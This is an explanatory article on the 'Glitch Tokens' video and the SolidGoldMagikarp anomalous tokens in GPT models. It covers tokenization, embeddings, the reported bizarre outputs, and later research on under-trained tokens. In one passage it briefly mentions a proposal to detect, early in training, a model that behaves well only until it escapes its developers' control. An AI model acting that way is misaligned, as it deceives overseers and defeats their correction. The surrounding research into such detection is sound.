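# Computerphile's "Glitch Tokens" video and the SolidGoldMagikarp tokens

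## What the video is, and how a language model reads text

"Glitch Tokens" is an educational video about a flaw in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The YouTube channel Computerphile published it in March 2023. Rob Miles, who explains AI safety to general audiences, presents it. A glitch token is a chunk of text that makes a language model respond wrongly or bizarrely, for instance by failing to repeat the chunk when asked. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which starts with a space. Researchers Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported it and more than a hundred similar strings in February 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed the risks of AI.

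### The video and its presenter

Computerphile is a computer science channel that launched in April 2013 as a sister to the mathematics channel Numberphile. Many of its presenters work at the University of Nottingham. Sean Riley films and edits the videos, as one contributor recounts in *Behind the Scenes*. TheTVDB's episode list, *Computerphile*, dates "Glitch Tokens" to 7 March 2023 and reprints the channel's official description, which calls the subject "Language Models' Achilles heel" and says the video is about mysterious words that "result in gibberish when entered into some large language models".

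An Achilles heel is a single weak spot in something otherwise strong, and "some" limits the claim to certain models. "Gibberish" is less precise, because the replies that journalists had published a month earlier were mostly readable English (a wrong word, an insult, a number) with no sensible connection to the request.

Miles appeared on the channel three times in under eight weeks that winter. "ChatGPT with Rob Miles" came out on 1 February, and the channel suggested in its description that ChatGPT "may not be dangerous, yet". "Bing Chat Behaving Badly", about the language model Microsoft had built into its search engine, followed on 24 March, though Miles had recorded it on 3 March, four days before "Glitch Tokens" went online. Those two videos deal with chatbots as finished products, while glitch tokens involve a lower layer, the conversion of typed text into something a model can process.

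### The press report and the video's viewers

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, about three months before the video appeared, and the strange strings had already been in the news by then. Rumbelow and Watkins, then at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, published their first post on 5 February 2023, according to *Glitch Tokens*, the LessWrong forum's index of posts on the subject. The main press report, Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*, followed within days. It quotes a tweet that Watkins sent on a Wednesday morning, almost certainly 8 February, and subscribers to an Australian mailing list were apparently discussing the article by the 10th.

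Reporters at Motherboard, Vice's technology desk, tried the strings themselves. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "TheNitromeFan", it returned "182", though it repeated the similar "TheNitroFan" correctly. They then asked who TheNitromeFan is, and ChatGPT answered that 182 is a number, not a person. If the fault had been only in copying, the second answer should have been about the name. ChatGPT instead processed the string as though the user had typed 182, unless both questions came in one conversation, where the first answer could have shaped the second.

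Watkins had just found out where several of the strings came from. They were the usernames of people on r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members had spent almost a decade counting upwards, one number per post, and had nearly reached five million. Six of the tokens matched usernames in the top ten of the group's hall of fame. Watkins said these people had "accidentally counted themselves into a kind of immortality". TheNitromeFan, whom Motherboard reached through Reddit, was amused that a supposedly near-perfect AI could malfunction at a simple word, and surprised by how many friends and strangers had got in touch about it.

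Vice's headline ended with the words "And Nobody Is Sure Why", which was slightly too strong. Rumbelow had given the reporters a partial cause, a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model, while adding that it did not account for all of the weirdness. Vice, writing a month before Miles's video, took the strings as a sign that AI models are "inscrutable black boxes". Rumbelow worried about reliability, because people build products on these models and need to know that an odd string will not set off dangerous behaviour. Watkins hoped the episode would persuade the industry to slow down. Motherboard's test with "182" bears directly on reliability, but it is much weaker evidence that the models are inscrutable, since Rumbelow, one of the discoverers, already had a partial explanation.

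Other outlets also covered the story, including the popular science site IFLScience on 9 February, in *Entering These "Unspeakable" Words Makes ChatGPT Act Strangely, Researchers Find* (Felton, 2023). On the Australian mailing list, Roger Clarke wrote that he missed the days when programmers "actually had a reasonable idea of what they were doing". David (2023), in a thread titled *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*, called the present Clarke described "the antithesis of good, professional Software Engineering".

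Watkins had warned Vice that a quick patch would leave the underlying problem in place. OpenAI patched ChatGPT on 14 February, three weeks before the video came out, so viewers who typed in the known strings would no longer have got the old replies. The term "glitch tokens" in the video's title was also new. Rumbelow and Watkins had mostly said "weird tokens". "Glitch tokens" spread during February through online discussion, where people also called them "forbidden", "cursed" and "unspeakable".

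On 14 February Rumbelow and Watkins had published a third post, on the origins of the strings. Two people commented under it that they had come from a "Numberphile" video, probably meaning this one and confusing the sister channels. Several of the unexplained strings came from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game that one of the two commenters knew well. The commenter explained that the game's English-speaking players gather mostly on Reddit and the chat service Discord, and that two large fan websites had disappeared in recent years, so the game's special terms would turn up in few other places. The commenter guessed that these strings had entered the vocabulary in much the same way as the r/counting names.

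The commenter applied the idea to " Leilan", a character who belongs to a set of siblings modelled on the four beasts of the Chinese constellations. The name of the white tiger, Haku, also appears in plenty of text unrelated to the game, whereas Leilan hardly does. But the commenter also pointed out that the list of glitch tokens included fragments of "Amaterasu" and "Tsukuyomi", Japanese deities whose names appear in many places. Scarcity outside one community therefore cannot fully explain which strings ended up on the list.

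### From text to tokens

A language model estimates which token comes next in a text. A token is a chunk of text that may be a word, part of a word or a symbol. To produce an answer, a program runs the model on the user's text, adds a likely next token to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 models share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, in which " SolidGoldMagikarp" is number 43,453. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins searched this vocabulary for anomalies.

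Designers could have chosen letters or whole words as the unit instead. Letters make every text several times longer, and a model's computing cost rises with length. Whole words leave no way to handle a misspelling or a new surname. Byte-pair encoding, which began in the 1990s as a method for compressing files, is a compromise. It starts from single symbols, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, makes that pair a new symbol, and repeats. Take the string "abababc":

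| Stage | Text | Counts of neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a b a b a b c | ab 3, ba 2, bc 1 |
| Merge "ab" into X | X X X c | XX 2, Xc 1 |
| Merge "XX" into Y | Y X c | YX 1, Xc 1 |

The second merge works from left to right, so the first two Xs become Y and the third stays as it is. The text has gone from seven symbols to three, and the vocabulary now consists of a, b, c, X (which stands for "ab") and Y (which stands for "abab"). In practice, merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the designers have chosen. GPT-2's designers allowed 50,000 merges on top of 256 basic symbols, one for each possible value of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. A special marker for the end of a document brings the total to 50,257.

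To tokenize new text, the program applies the same merges in the same order. With the toy vocabulary, "abc" becomes Xc and "ababab" becomes YX, while "ba" stays as two symbols because no merge covers it.

GPT-2's real vocabulary contains tokens similar to those in the toy example. When software converts text wrongly from one character encoding to another, it can produce long runs of the two characters "ÃÂ". The vocabulary has a token for that pair and others for runs of 4, 8, 16 and 32 characters, the same doubling that turned "ab" into "abab". The procedure that chose these tokens counts pairs without regard to meaning, so a garbled character, a line of website code or the name of a very active Reddit user can become a token if it appears often enough.

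Byte-pair encoding also keeps the intermediate products of its merges, so both "StreamerBot" and the longer "TPPStreamerBot", the username of an automated account that posted updates about an online Pokémon game, have their own tokens. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" starts with a space because GPT-2's tokenizer, before counting pairs, splits text roughly at word boundaries and leaves each space attached to the word after it. The same word can therefore become different tokens with and without a space before it. At the very start of a text, with no space before it, "SolidGoldMagikarp" has no token of its own, and the tokenizer breaks it into several shorter pieces.

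The model receives only the numbers. The number 43,453 doesn't indicate which letters the string contains, or that it resembles "SolidGold" followed by the name of a Pokémon. A model can learn about a token's spelling only indirectly, from how people use the string in text. This explains an observation that Watkins described to Vice. An earlier GPT-3 model answered a request to repeat "StreamerBot" with an insult, but Watkins said it would have repeated "streamer dot" or "streamer clot" perfectly. These strings look similar to a human reader, but the tokenizer splits the altered versions into common pieces, so the model receives an entirely different list of numbers.

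Engineers build the tokenizer before they train the model, sometimes from different text than they use for training. They cannot easily change the vocabulary once training has begun, because every part of the model that deals with tokens depends on how the tokens are numbered.

### Embeddings, output scores and temperature

A token's number is only a label, so arithmetic on it would be meaningless. The model therefore first looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculations. You can picture an embedding as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. The smallest GPT-2 model uses 768 numbers per token, and the largest GPT-3 model uses 12,288. The embedding table for the smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, or about 38.6 million values.

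These values start out random. During training, the model processes a huge quantity of text, and at each position it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is close to zero if that probability was near 1 and large if it was near 0. The program averages the penalty over a large batch of text, then shifts the model's internal values, including the embeddings, slightly in the direction that would have lowered the average. After many thousands of these shifts, tokens that people use in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings.

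The model passes the embeddings through many layers of calculation, which combine information from all the tokens in the text so far. These layers produce one list of numbers, h, that summarises what should come next. The model compares h with a list of the same length for each token in the vocabulary, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The sum is that token's output score, or logit. GPT-2 takes these lists from its embedding table, so the same 768 numbers that represent a token in the input are also used to compute its output score.

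Output scores can be any size, positive or negative. To turn them into probabilities, the program divides each score z by a setting called the temperature, T, takes the exponential, and divides by the total over all tokens:

p(token) = exp(z / T) ÷ sum of exp(z / T) over the whole vocabulary

Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" only three tokens were possible, with scores of 4 for " mat", 3 for " floor" and 1 for " moon". At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 71, 26 and 4 percent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the most likely token even more likely, with probabilities of about 88, 12 and 0.2 percent. Raising it to 2 makes the probabilities more even, at about 55, 33 and 12 percent. The program then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, which is why a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

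At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs treat that setting as a special case and always take the token with the highest output score. Without a random draw, repeated runs on the same text should give the same output. Researchers often use this setting to test how a model responds to a particular string, because it removes chance as an explanation for a strange reply.

Asking a language model to repeat a string is about the simplest test there is, because the correct answer is already in the prompt. When the string is a single token, the model only has to give that token the highest of its 50,257 output scores at the right step. It does this easily for ordinary words.

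## How the tokens were found and what the models said

### Optimised prompts and clusters

Rumbelow and Watkins wrote *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) mainly to describe a tool that searches for the prompt most likely to make a language model produce a chosen output. They came across the strange tokens in January 2023 while examining how models arrange their vocabulary.

The tool adapts a technique from image recognition. A researcher gives an image classifier a picture of random noise, then changes the pixels a little at a time in whichever direction raises the classifier's score for "goldfish". The final picture has scales and fins but isn't of any particular goldfish. It shows what the classifier has learned to respond to. If it contained only water, the researcher would know that the classifier had learned to detect the places where goldfish live, and that it would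 label any watery picture a goldfish.

Pixels can change by tiny amounts, but a prompt has to consist of whole tokens, and no token lies halfway between " cat" and " dog". Rumbelow and Watkins therefore adjusted the embeddings but kept them close to those of real tokens. This can work only if tokens with related meanings have similar embeddings. They confirmed this with k-means clustering, which starts from random centres, assigns every token to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its tokens, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Many of the groups made sense, and similar groups formed from different random starts.

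They then looked up the token nearest the centre of each group, expecting a typical member. Instead, the same few tokens kept appearing across runs, including " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". The token nearest a group's centre rarely belonged to that group.

They first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had embeddings close to zero. They then guessed that many of them lay close to the centroid, the average position of all 50,257 embeddings. This was true for the smallest GPT-2 model and for GPT-J, an openly released model with the same vocabulary. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is the fifth closest token to the centroid, at a distance of 0.0628. The average token is about sixteen times as far away, at 1.003. The 28 closest tokens all lie between 0.0618 and 0.0642 from the centroid.

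A token near the centroid of the whole vocabulary can be the nearest token to the centre of a group it has nothing to do with, because the group's members are widely scattered around that centre. Their average squared distance from the centroid equals their average squared distance from the group's centre, plus the squared distance between that centre and the centroid. For a group in GPT-J whose members are about 1 from the centroid and whose centre is 0.5 from it, a typical member is √(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87, from the group's centre, while " SolidGoldMagikarp", almost at the centroid, is only about 0.5 away. A reader told Rumbelow and Watkins that this is a known effect called hubness, in which a few points in a space with many dimensions tend to be close neighbours of a great many others.

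In GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2 model, the pattern is reversed. Ordinary words such as " It" and " That" are closest to the centroid, while "rawdownload", " RandomRedditor" and " TheNitrome" are among the farthest tokens. The pattern has exceptions even in the smallest GPT-2, where four weird tokens from online shops and websites, including "inventoryQuantity" and "natureconservancy", are among the 20 farthest from the centroid. The two researchers found the tokens through distance from the centroid, but that distance does not define them.

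It may still affect behaviour. GPT-2 and GPT-J were not trained to follow instructions, so Rumbelow and Watkins showed each model three examples of a string followed by the same string, then gave it a new string to copy. The table shows the share of strings copied correctly.

| Model | 85 weird tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT2-xl | 51% | 98% | 94% |
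| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The models had little trouble with the nonsense strings, so an unfamiliar appearance cannot explain their failures on the weird tokens. GPT2-xl copied the weird tokens best, although GPT-J is much larger and made no mistakes on the other strings. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that being close to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat. Three models are too few to test this idea, especially since they also differ in size and training.

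### Sweeping the vocabulary

Google searches found nothing substantial about the strings, so the two researchers asked ChatGPT, which repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". ChatGPT was poorly suited to experiments because users could not set its temperature and OpenAI was changing it from day to day. They moved to davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, and ran it at temperature 0. They also worded the request to repeat a string in twelve slightly different ways.

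To find the rest of the weird tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins put all 50,257 tokens into "please repeat" prompts and sent them to davinci-instruct-beta. A program compared each reply with the original token, ignoring capitals and quotation marks, and ruled out all but a few thousand. They divided the remaining tokens into lists of 50 and asked ChatGPT to repeat each list as accurately as possible. That left 374 tokens, about 0.7 percent of the vocabulary.

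They called 241 of these "merely confused". Most are pieces of familiar words that people seldom see alone. ChatGPT repeated "ysics" as "physics", "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty". They called the other 133 "truly weird". These tokens made ChatGPT stall or produce something unrelated, or made davinci-instruct-beta give an insulting, sinister or bizarre reply.

A token stayed on the list only if both models failed to repeat it, so the sweep would have dropped any token that only davinci-instruct-beta failed to repeat. The division into weird and confused tokens was a matter of judgement. " Leilan" and "aterasu" are on the list of merely confused tokens, but Rumbelow and Watkins later added both to the weird list, which grew to 141. A reader also found that ChatGPT could repeat and translate "天", the Chinese character for "sky", although it is on the weird list.

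### What the models replied

Most of the replies below came from davinci-instruct-beta.

| Kind of reply | String in the request | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | " SolidGoldMagikarp" | "distribute" |
| Substitution of another weird token | "EStreamFrame" | "SpaceEngineers" |
| Evasion | various | "I can't hear you" |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk" |
| Odd spelling | "SpaceEngineers" | "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D" |
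| Different answers at temperature 0 | " guiActiveUn" | "You are not a robot" or "You are a banana" |

The two answers to " guiActiveUn" came up about equally often, although a model at temperature 0 should give the same answer every time. Rumbelow and Watkins first noticed this inconsistency with "StreamerBot", when repeating the request that had produced an insult often produced an evasion instead. Other tokens gave very consistent results. All twelve wordings of the request to repeat " Dragonbound" produced the single word "Deity".

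Some substitutes were visibly related to the original. The models repeated " Skydragon" as "Dragons" or "Spirits", and "InstoreAndOnline" as "Institute" or "Instruction". ChatGPT's substitutes were consistent at first but changed over time. It first repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers", then as "406" a couple of weeks later, and after that it stopped at the opening quotation mark. It stopped in the same way on most of the weird tokens.

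Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that the fragment " newcom", the beginning of "newcomer", occurred in about 15 percent of the many thousands of replies they collected from davinci-instruct-beta, far more often than chance would suggest. The models could repeat " newcom" without difficulty, and it did not keep appearing in replies from GPT-2 or GPT-J. Nobody could explain this beyond guessing that the fragment had some special position among GPT-3's embeddings, which OpenAI had not released.

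Readers' experiments with ChatGPT help explain some of the evasions, because it seemed to answer as if the token were missing from the prompt. One reader asked what "龍喚士" ("dragon caller") is, and ChatGPT asked for more context. When the reader told it to repeat the question, it answered "What is?" Another asked in Japanese who Zeus is, using the weird token "ゼウス", and ChatGPT replied that it was ChatGPT. Without the name, the Japanese question means "Who are you?", so the answer made sense. In other cases, ChatGPT filled the gap using the surrounding words. Given a line about a " Mechdragon" from New Orleans, it returned a line about a person from New Orleans.

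When asked to repeat " petertodd", davinci-instruct-beta gave the most ominous-sounding reply, spelling out "nothing is fair in this world of madness" letter by letter. The request ended with "immediately!", a word that appears in none of the twelve standard wordings. Trying 133 tokens in twelve wordings takes 1,596 prompts, and the two researchers ran many of them several times, so they had many replies to choose striking examples from. Apart from the estimate for " newcom", they did not publish how often each kind of reply occurred.

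The wording of a request can also make a model's output menacing. A reader of the second post by Rumbelow and Watkins gave a list of the weird tokens to text-davinci-003, another GPT-3 model. The reader described the list as a coded language that something had invented to describe itself, and asked for a sentence in that language. The model wrote about "a powerful being". When the reader sent the same request without the tokens, the model wrote about "a sentient being" striving to fulfil its purpose. The reader had been half alarmed by the first result and found the second "deeply reassuring".

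### Matching instruct models to their base models

Related models sometimes substituted similar words for a token. On 2 February 2023, three days before the first LessWrong post, a contributor to the Twitter thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) reported that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", while text-davinci-002 gave "disperse" and code-davinci-002 often gave either word.

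In *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, published a week later, the pseudonymous researcher janus (2023) used weird tokens to test which models share an origin. Developers make an instruct model by training a base model, which has learned only to predict text, to follow instructions. If a weird token's effect depends on its embedding's random starting values, then models that share a starting point should make similar mistakes, and unrelated models should not.

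To check, janus asked several models to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", started their answers with "The word is" and an opening quotation mark, and recorded the probability of each possible next token. "Disperse" begins with the token "dis" and "distribute" with "dist".

| Model | "dis" | "dist" |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (base) | 32.04% | 32.74% |
| text-davinci-002 (instruct) | 99.99% | almost 0 |
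| text-davinci-003 (instruct) | 0.15% | 99.84% |
| davinci (an older base model) | 0.04% | 0.003% |

The base model was split almost evenly between the two words, and further training pushed each instruct model towards one of them. This is a strong match, but people already knew that both models were based on code-davinci-002, so the result mainly confirmed that the method can work. The method also worked well for text-curie-001, whose favoured token had a probability of 2.8 percent in the base model curie and less than 0.01 percent in every other base model.

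The remaining matches are weaker. For the smallest pair, text-ada-001 and ada, the token used to match them had a probability of 0.30 percent in ada, the supposed parent, and 0.20 percent in the unrelated davinci. Two instruct models matched none of the candidates. One was davinci-instruct-beta, which gave most of the bizarre replies. A commenter on *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* praised the work but asked for false and missed matches to be measured properly, using models whose ancestry is known.

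In the post, a collaborator, JDP, also proposed using such fingerprints for safety. JDP hoped to recognise, early in training, a model that would behave well only until it left its developers' control, so that the developers could stop the run and start again from different random numbers. Another commenter objected that the test in the post had picked up differences in starting values that were probably meaningless. A useful detector would have to ignore those differences and respond only to differences in how a model will act.

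### Where the names came from, and the patch

The two researchers spent part of February tracing the strings. Several were the names of prolific r/counting users, as Watkins had told Vice. " davidjl" is a shortened form of one of these, davidjl123. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string “ davidjl”* puts that user at the top of the old forum's table with 163,477 posts. A scrape of the forum would repeat the same few names many times, with very little ordinary writing around them.

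Many more of the tokens come from computer games. Ten come from Kerbal Space Program, a game about building and flying spacecraft. The researchers found one of these, "srfN", in a player's saved game. "ForgeModLoader" appears in logs from Minecraft and "PsyNetMessage" in logs from Rocket League. "quickShip", "isSpecialOrderable" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" come from the code behind an online shop, where the researchers found them attached to what looked like an ivory-coloured dress.

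The tokens " Skydragon" and " Dragonbound", like " Leilan", come from the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. So does " サーティワン", the English "thirty-one" written in Japanese characters. The ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins, known for its 31 flavours, once sponsored a dungeon in the game, and seven things in it had names beginning with that word.

" petertodd" and " gmaxwell" match the online names of two Bitcoin developers, Peter Todd and Greg Maxwell. Maxwell commented under the first post and guessed that the text used to build the tokenizer had included a lot of online abuse of both men, and that OpenAI had later filtered it out of the training text. Other readers disputed this. The researchers could not explain "?????-?????-", which had drawn one of the rudest insults. By September 2024, when *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* appeared on LessWrong, searching OpenWebText, a public re-creation of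 GPT-2's training text, had helped identify a source for almost every string on the researchers' list.

On 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins reported that OpenAI had patched ChatGPT, but noted that they could still get very strange behaviour from the davinci-instruct model in OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out models. Miles may have recorded "Glitch Tokens" before or after the patch, since Computerphile's descriptions, as TheTVDB reprints them, give a recording date for his video on Bing but not for this one. Either way, people could still demonstrate the fault in the playground when the video came out.

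## Why these tokens confuse a model

### From a frequent string to an untrained embedding

The usual explanation is that the strings behind these tokens occur often in the text used to build the tokenizer but rarely or never in the text used to train the model. Byte-pair encoding gives each string a token because it is frequent, but training hardly adjusts that token's embedding. When a user later types the string, the model receives an input it hasn't learned to respond to. Researchers call such tokens under-trained.

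Rumbelow and Watkins proposed this in their first post. They suspected that OpenAI had chosen the training text more carefully than the web pages used to build the vocabulary.

The first step is easiest to check when developers publish the text used to train their tokenizer, as the developers of the programming model StarCoder2 did. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several of StarCoder2's strangest tokens to single documents. One document repeated a string of mock Latin to show how long a variable name can be in Java. Another listed solutions to a Wordle game by dialect and added "Ostschwizertütsch" to the vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding counts every occurrence, including repeats within a document, so one repetitive file can be enough to create a token.

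The third step depends on how the model stores its tokens. Many models keep one table of embeddings for reading tokens and a separate table of output vectors for scoring them. In these models, the input embedding of a token that never occurs in the training text keeps its random starting value, unless the developers apply weight decay to it, which pulls it slightly towards zero at every training step. In *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, fi-le attributed about 936 unusually small embeddings in an open OpenAI model to a lack of training combined with weight decay, but a commenter replied that developers normally exempt embeddings from the decay.

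Rumbelow and Watkins had no good argument for why weird tokens gather near the centroid in GPT-J. Under-training could explain this, because embeddings start with small random values and spread outwards as they are trained, so untrained ones stay near the middle. It would also explain why the 28 closest tokens are almost the same distance from the centroid. GPT-J's embeddings have 4,096 entries, and random vectors with that many entries typically differ in length by only about 1 percent.

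Output vectors behave differently, because the model scores every token in the vocabulary at every step. If p is the probability the model gave a token, y is 1 when that token came next and 0 when it did not, and h is the model's output list, the basic training rule is:

change in the token's output vector = −(step size) × (p − y) × h

For a token that never occurs, y is always 0. Each training step moves its vector slightly away from h, which lowers its score. All the absent tokens move in roughly the same direction, so the model learns never to predict them.

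GPT-2 uses one table for both input embeddings and output scores. A commenter under the first post pointed out that an absent token's embedding in GPT-2 therefore does change, but only in ways that lower its output score, and its value as an input is a by-product. So "hardly adjusted" accurately describes GPT-J's input embeddings but not GPT-2's. The commenter also believed that GPT-3 has separate tables and warned against applying GPT-2's clustering results to it.

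### Reading a token and printing it

A model may fail to recognise a glitch token in its input or fail to produce it in its output. Asking the model to repeat the token tests both abilities, so a wrong reply does not show which one failed.

ChatGPT's failure on Motherboard's question about who TheNitromeFan is suggests a problem with reading the name, since ChatGPT could have answered without printing it. GPT-2 seems less affected by such tokens. In the forum thread *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens*, a participant inserted a long run of "ÃÂ" into the middle of "Paris is the capital of" and reported that GPT-2 mostly ignores glitch tokens that appear out of context.

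A model can fail to print a glitch token even when it has identified the right token. Suppose that vectors have only two entries, and that the glitch token has the vector (0.1, 0.1) while two ordinary tokens, A and B, have (1, 1) and (−1, −1). To print the glitch token, the model might produce an output h that points in the same direction as the token's vector. The table gives the scores for that output and two others.

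| Output h | Glitch token | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| (10, 10) | 2 | 20 | −20 |
| (−1, −1) | −0.2 | −2 | 2 |

In the first row, the glitch token scores 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02, while A scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, so the model prints A. A stronger output in the same direction multiplies both scores by the same amount, so A still scores higher. If the output points the opposite way, as in the third row, the glitch token outscores A, but B scores higher than both.

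A LessWrong commenter ran the check in the first row on the smallest GPT-2. For every token, the commenter aimed the output at the token's own vector and checked whether another token scored higher. The resulting list closely resembled the list of weird tokens. The commenter suggested that something similar caused " SolidGoldMagikarp" to turn into "distribute", and predicted that the smallest GPT-2 would say "pioneer" or "pioneers" instead. The model failed to print the tokens, as predicted, but it did not print " pione" in their place. The check identifies tokens that are hard to produce, but it does not reliably predict what the model will print instead.

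Another LessWrong post generalised the argument. In the toy example, the glitch token's vector is a weighted average of the other two, 0.55 × (1, 1) + 0.45 × (−1, −1). Its score is therefore the same weighted average of their scores, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. In any number of dimensions, if a token's vector lies strictly inside the cloud of the others, some other token always scores higher, so the model can never print it at temperature 0. The post conjectured that the unspeakable tokens are interior points of this kind.

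The author's software couldn't compute the boundary of such a cloud in 4,096 dimensions, so the author drew 3 million random directions and treated each as an output h. For each one, the author recorded which of GPT-J's 50,257 tokens scored highest, which a token inside the boundary can never do.

- 510 tokens, about 1 percent of the vocabulary, never won.
- They included 85 of the 133 weird tokens, or 64 percent, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp".
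- In a control run with random vectors in place of GPT-J's embeddings, every token won at least 16 times.

The author acknowledged that the other 48 weird tokens cannot be interior points, because each won at least once. Failing to win does not prove that a token is interior, because 3 million directions are a small sample of a space that large. The 510 also included 72 of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are single letters, digits and punctuation marks that any working model prints all the time.

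The choice of model is also a problem, because the proof assumes a single table for input and output, as in GPT-2, but GPT-J has two and adds a fixed number to each token's output score. If the experiment used the input embeddings, as the description suggests, it shows that weird tokens have unusual positions but not whether GPT-J can print them.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) had already answered this exactly for GPT-2 in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. They searched for tokens that can't get the highest score for any output h. Their method starts with the LessWrong commenter's check, aiming h at the token's own vector. If another token scores higher, it reflects h across the boundary between the two tokens and tries again, up to 2,500 times. If that fails, a slower procedure either finds an output that gives the token the highest score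 or proves that none exists. They found impossible tokens in 13 of 143 translation models but in none of seven language models, including GPT-2, where the search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average.

For each glitch token, there is therefore some output that would make GPT-2 print it, but the model lacks training in producing that output. Grivas and colleagues noted that a token may be very hard to produce without being impossible, and found that rare tokens were generally the hardest to produce.

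A reader used Rumbelow and Watkins's prompt tool to get GPT-2 to predict " SolidGoldMagikarp" with more than 99 percent probability. The tool was allowed to change 10 percent of the tokens in a passage, and it inserted " SolidGoldMagikarp" wherever it could. When the reader penalised this repetition, the tool never succeeded. GPT-2 could copy the token after seeing it many times, but the reader found no other way to get the model to predict it.

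### Testing under-training directly

Land and Bartolo, then at the AI company Cohere, searched each model's weights for under-trained tokens, using one of two indicators depending on the model. Afterward, they tested the candidates by prompting the model.

For a model with separate tables, the indicator is the length of the token's input embedding. A very short embedding suggests that training rarely touched it. For a model with a single table, they started from tokens that almost certainly never occur, such as unused placeholders, and averaged their output vectors. They then measured how closely each token's vector points in the same direction as this average u:

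distance = 1 − (w · u) ÷ (length of w × length of u)

The distance is 0 when the token's vector w points the same way as u, and 1 when the two are at right angles. A token with a small distance is suspect, because the vectors of tokens absent from the training data all move in a similar direction during training.

Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2 percent of each vocabulary and put each token into three repetitive prompts. The first showed a device repeatedly copying its input exactly. The second was a question about what the string means, following an example in which the answer began by repeating the string. The third repeated the token many times. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1 percent where it should have come next.

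They checked the method on OLMo v1.7, a model with public training data. The indicators closely tracked how often each token occurred in training, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. They also prompted the model with all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191, about nine in ten of which were in the top 2 percent ranked by the indicators. This check is the most direct evidence for the third step of the explanation because it compares embeddings with actual token counts.

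Typically, 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary failed in the models tested. The results are also relevant to the second step, the mismatch between the two bodies of text, because several models share a tokenizer but were trained on different text.

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | 67 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2's | 200 of 999 |
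| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX's | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 | GPT-NeoX's | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokenizer from the same dataset they used to train the model, and it has very few bad tokens. OLMo's developers reused that tokenizer with other training text, and the number rose to 178. GPT-2's tokenizer shows the same pattern. The models also differ in size and training method, so neither comparison is a controlled experiment.

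They also suggest a simpler explanation than distance from the centroid. GPT2-xl copied the weird tokens better than GPT-J did, perhaps because GPT-J saw fewer of them in training.

" SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J and Phi-2 but is not among the confirmed tokens in GPT-2. The test prompts repeat a token many times, and the reader with the prompt tool got GPT-2 to produce " SolidGoldMagikarp" the same way. Land and Bartolo warned that tokens that pass their strict test can still cause errors in ordinary use. The test measures only whether a model can produce a token, so its results don't explain why one token produces an insult and another a wrong word.

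The researchers could not inspect the internal numbers of commercial models, which are secret, so they asked each model to reformat a list of supposed passwords without changing any of them. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the suspect strings. Some of these models then could not tell their wrong copies from the originals.

### Fragments left over from merging

A token can also be rare because a longer token has replaced it. This is the central idea of *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, in which a LessWrong contributor counted suspicious tokens in OpenWebText, a re-creation of GPT-2's training text.

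| Token | Number in vocabulary | Count in OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| " TheNitrome" | 42,089 | 0 |
| " TheNitromeFan" | 42,090 | 0 |
| "oreAndOnline" | 40,240 | 0 |
| "InstoreAndOnline" | 40,241 | 0 |
| "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" | 40,242 | 1 |
| " practition" | 17,629 | 13 |
| " practitioners" | 24,068 | 14,646 |
| " practitioner" | 32,110 | 9,942 |

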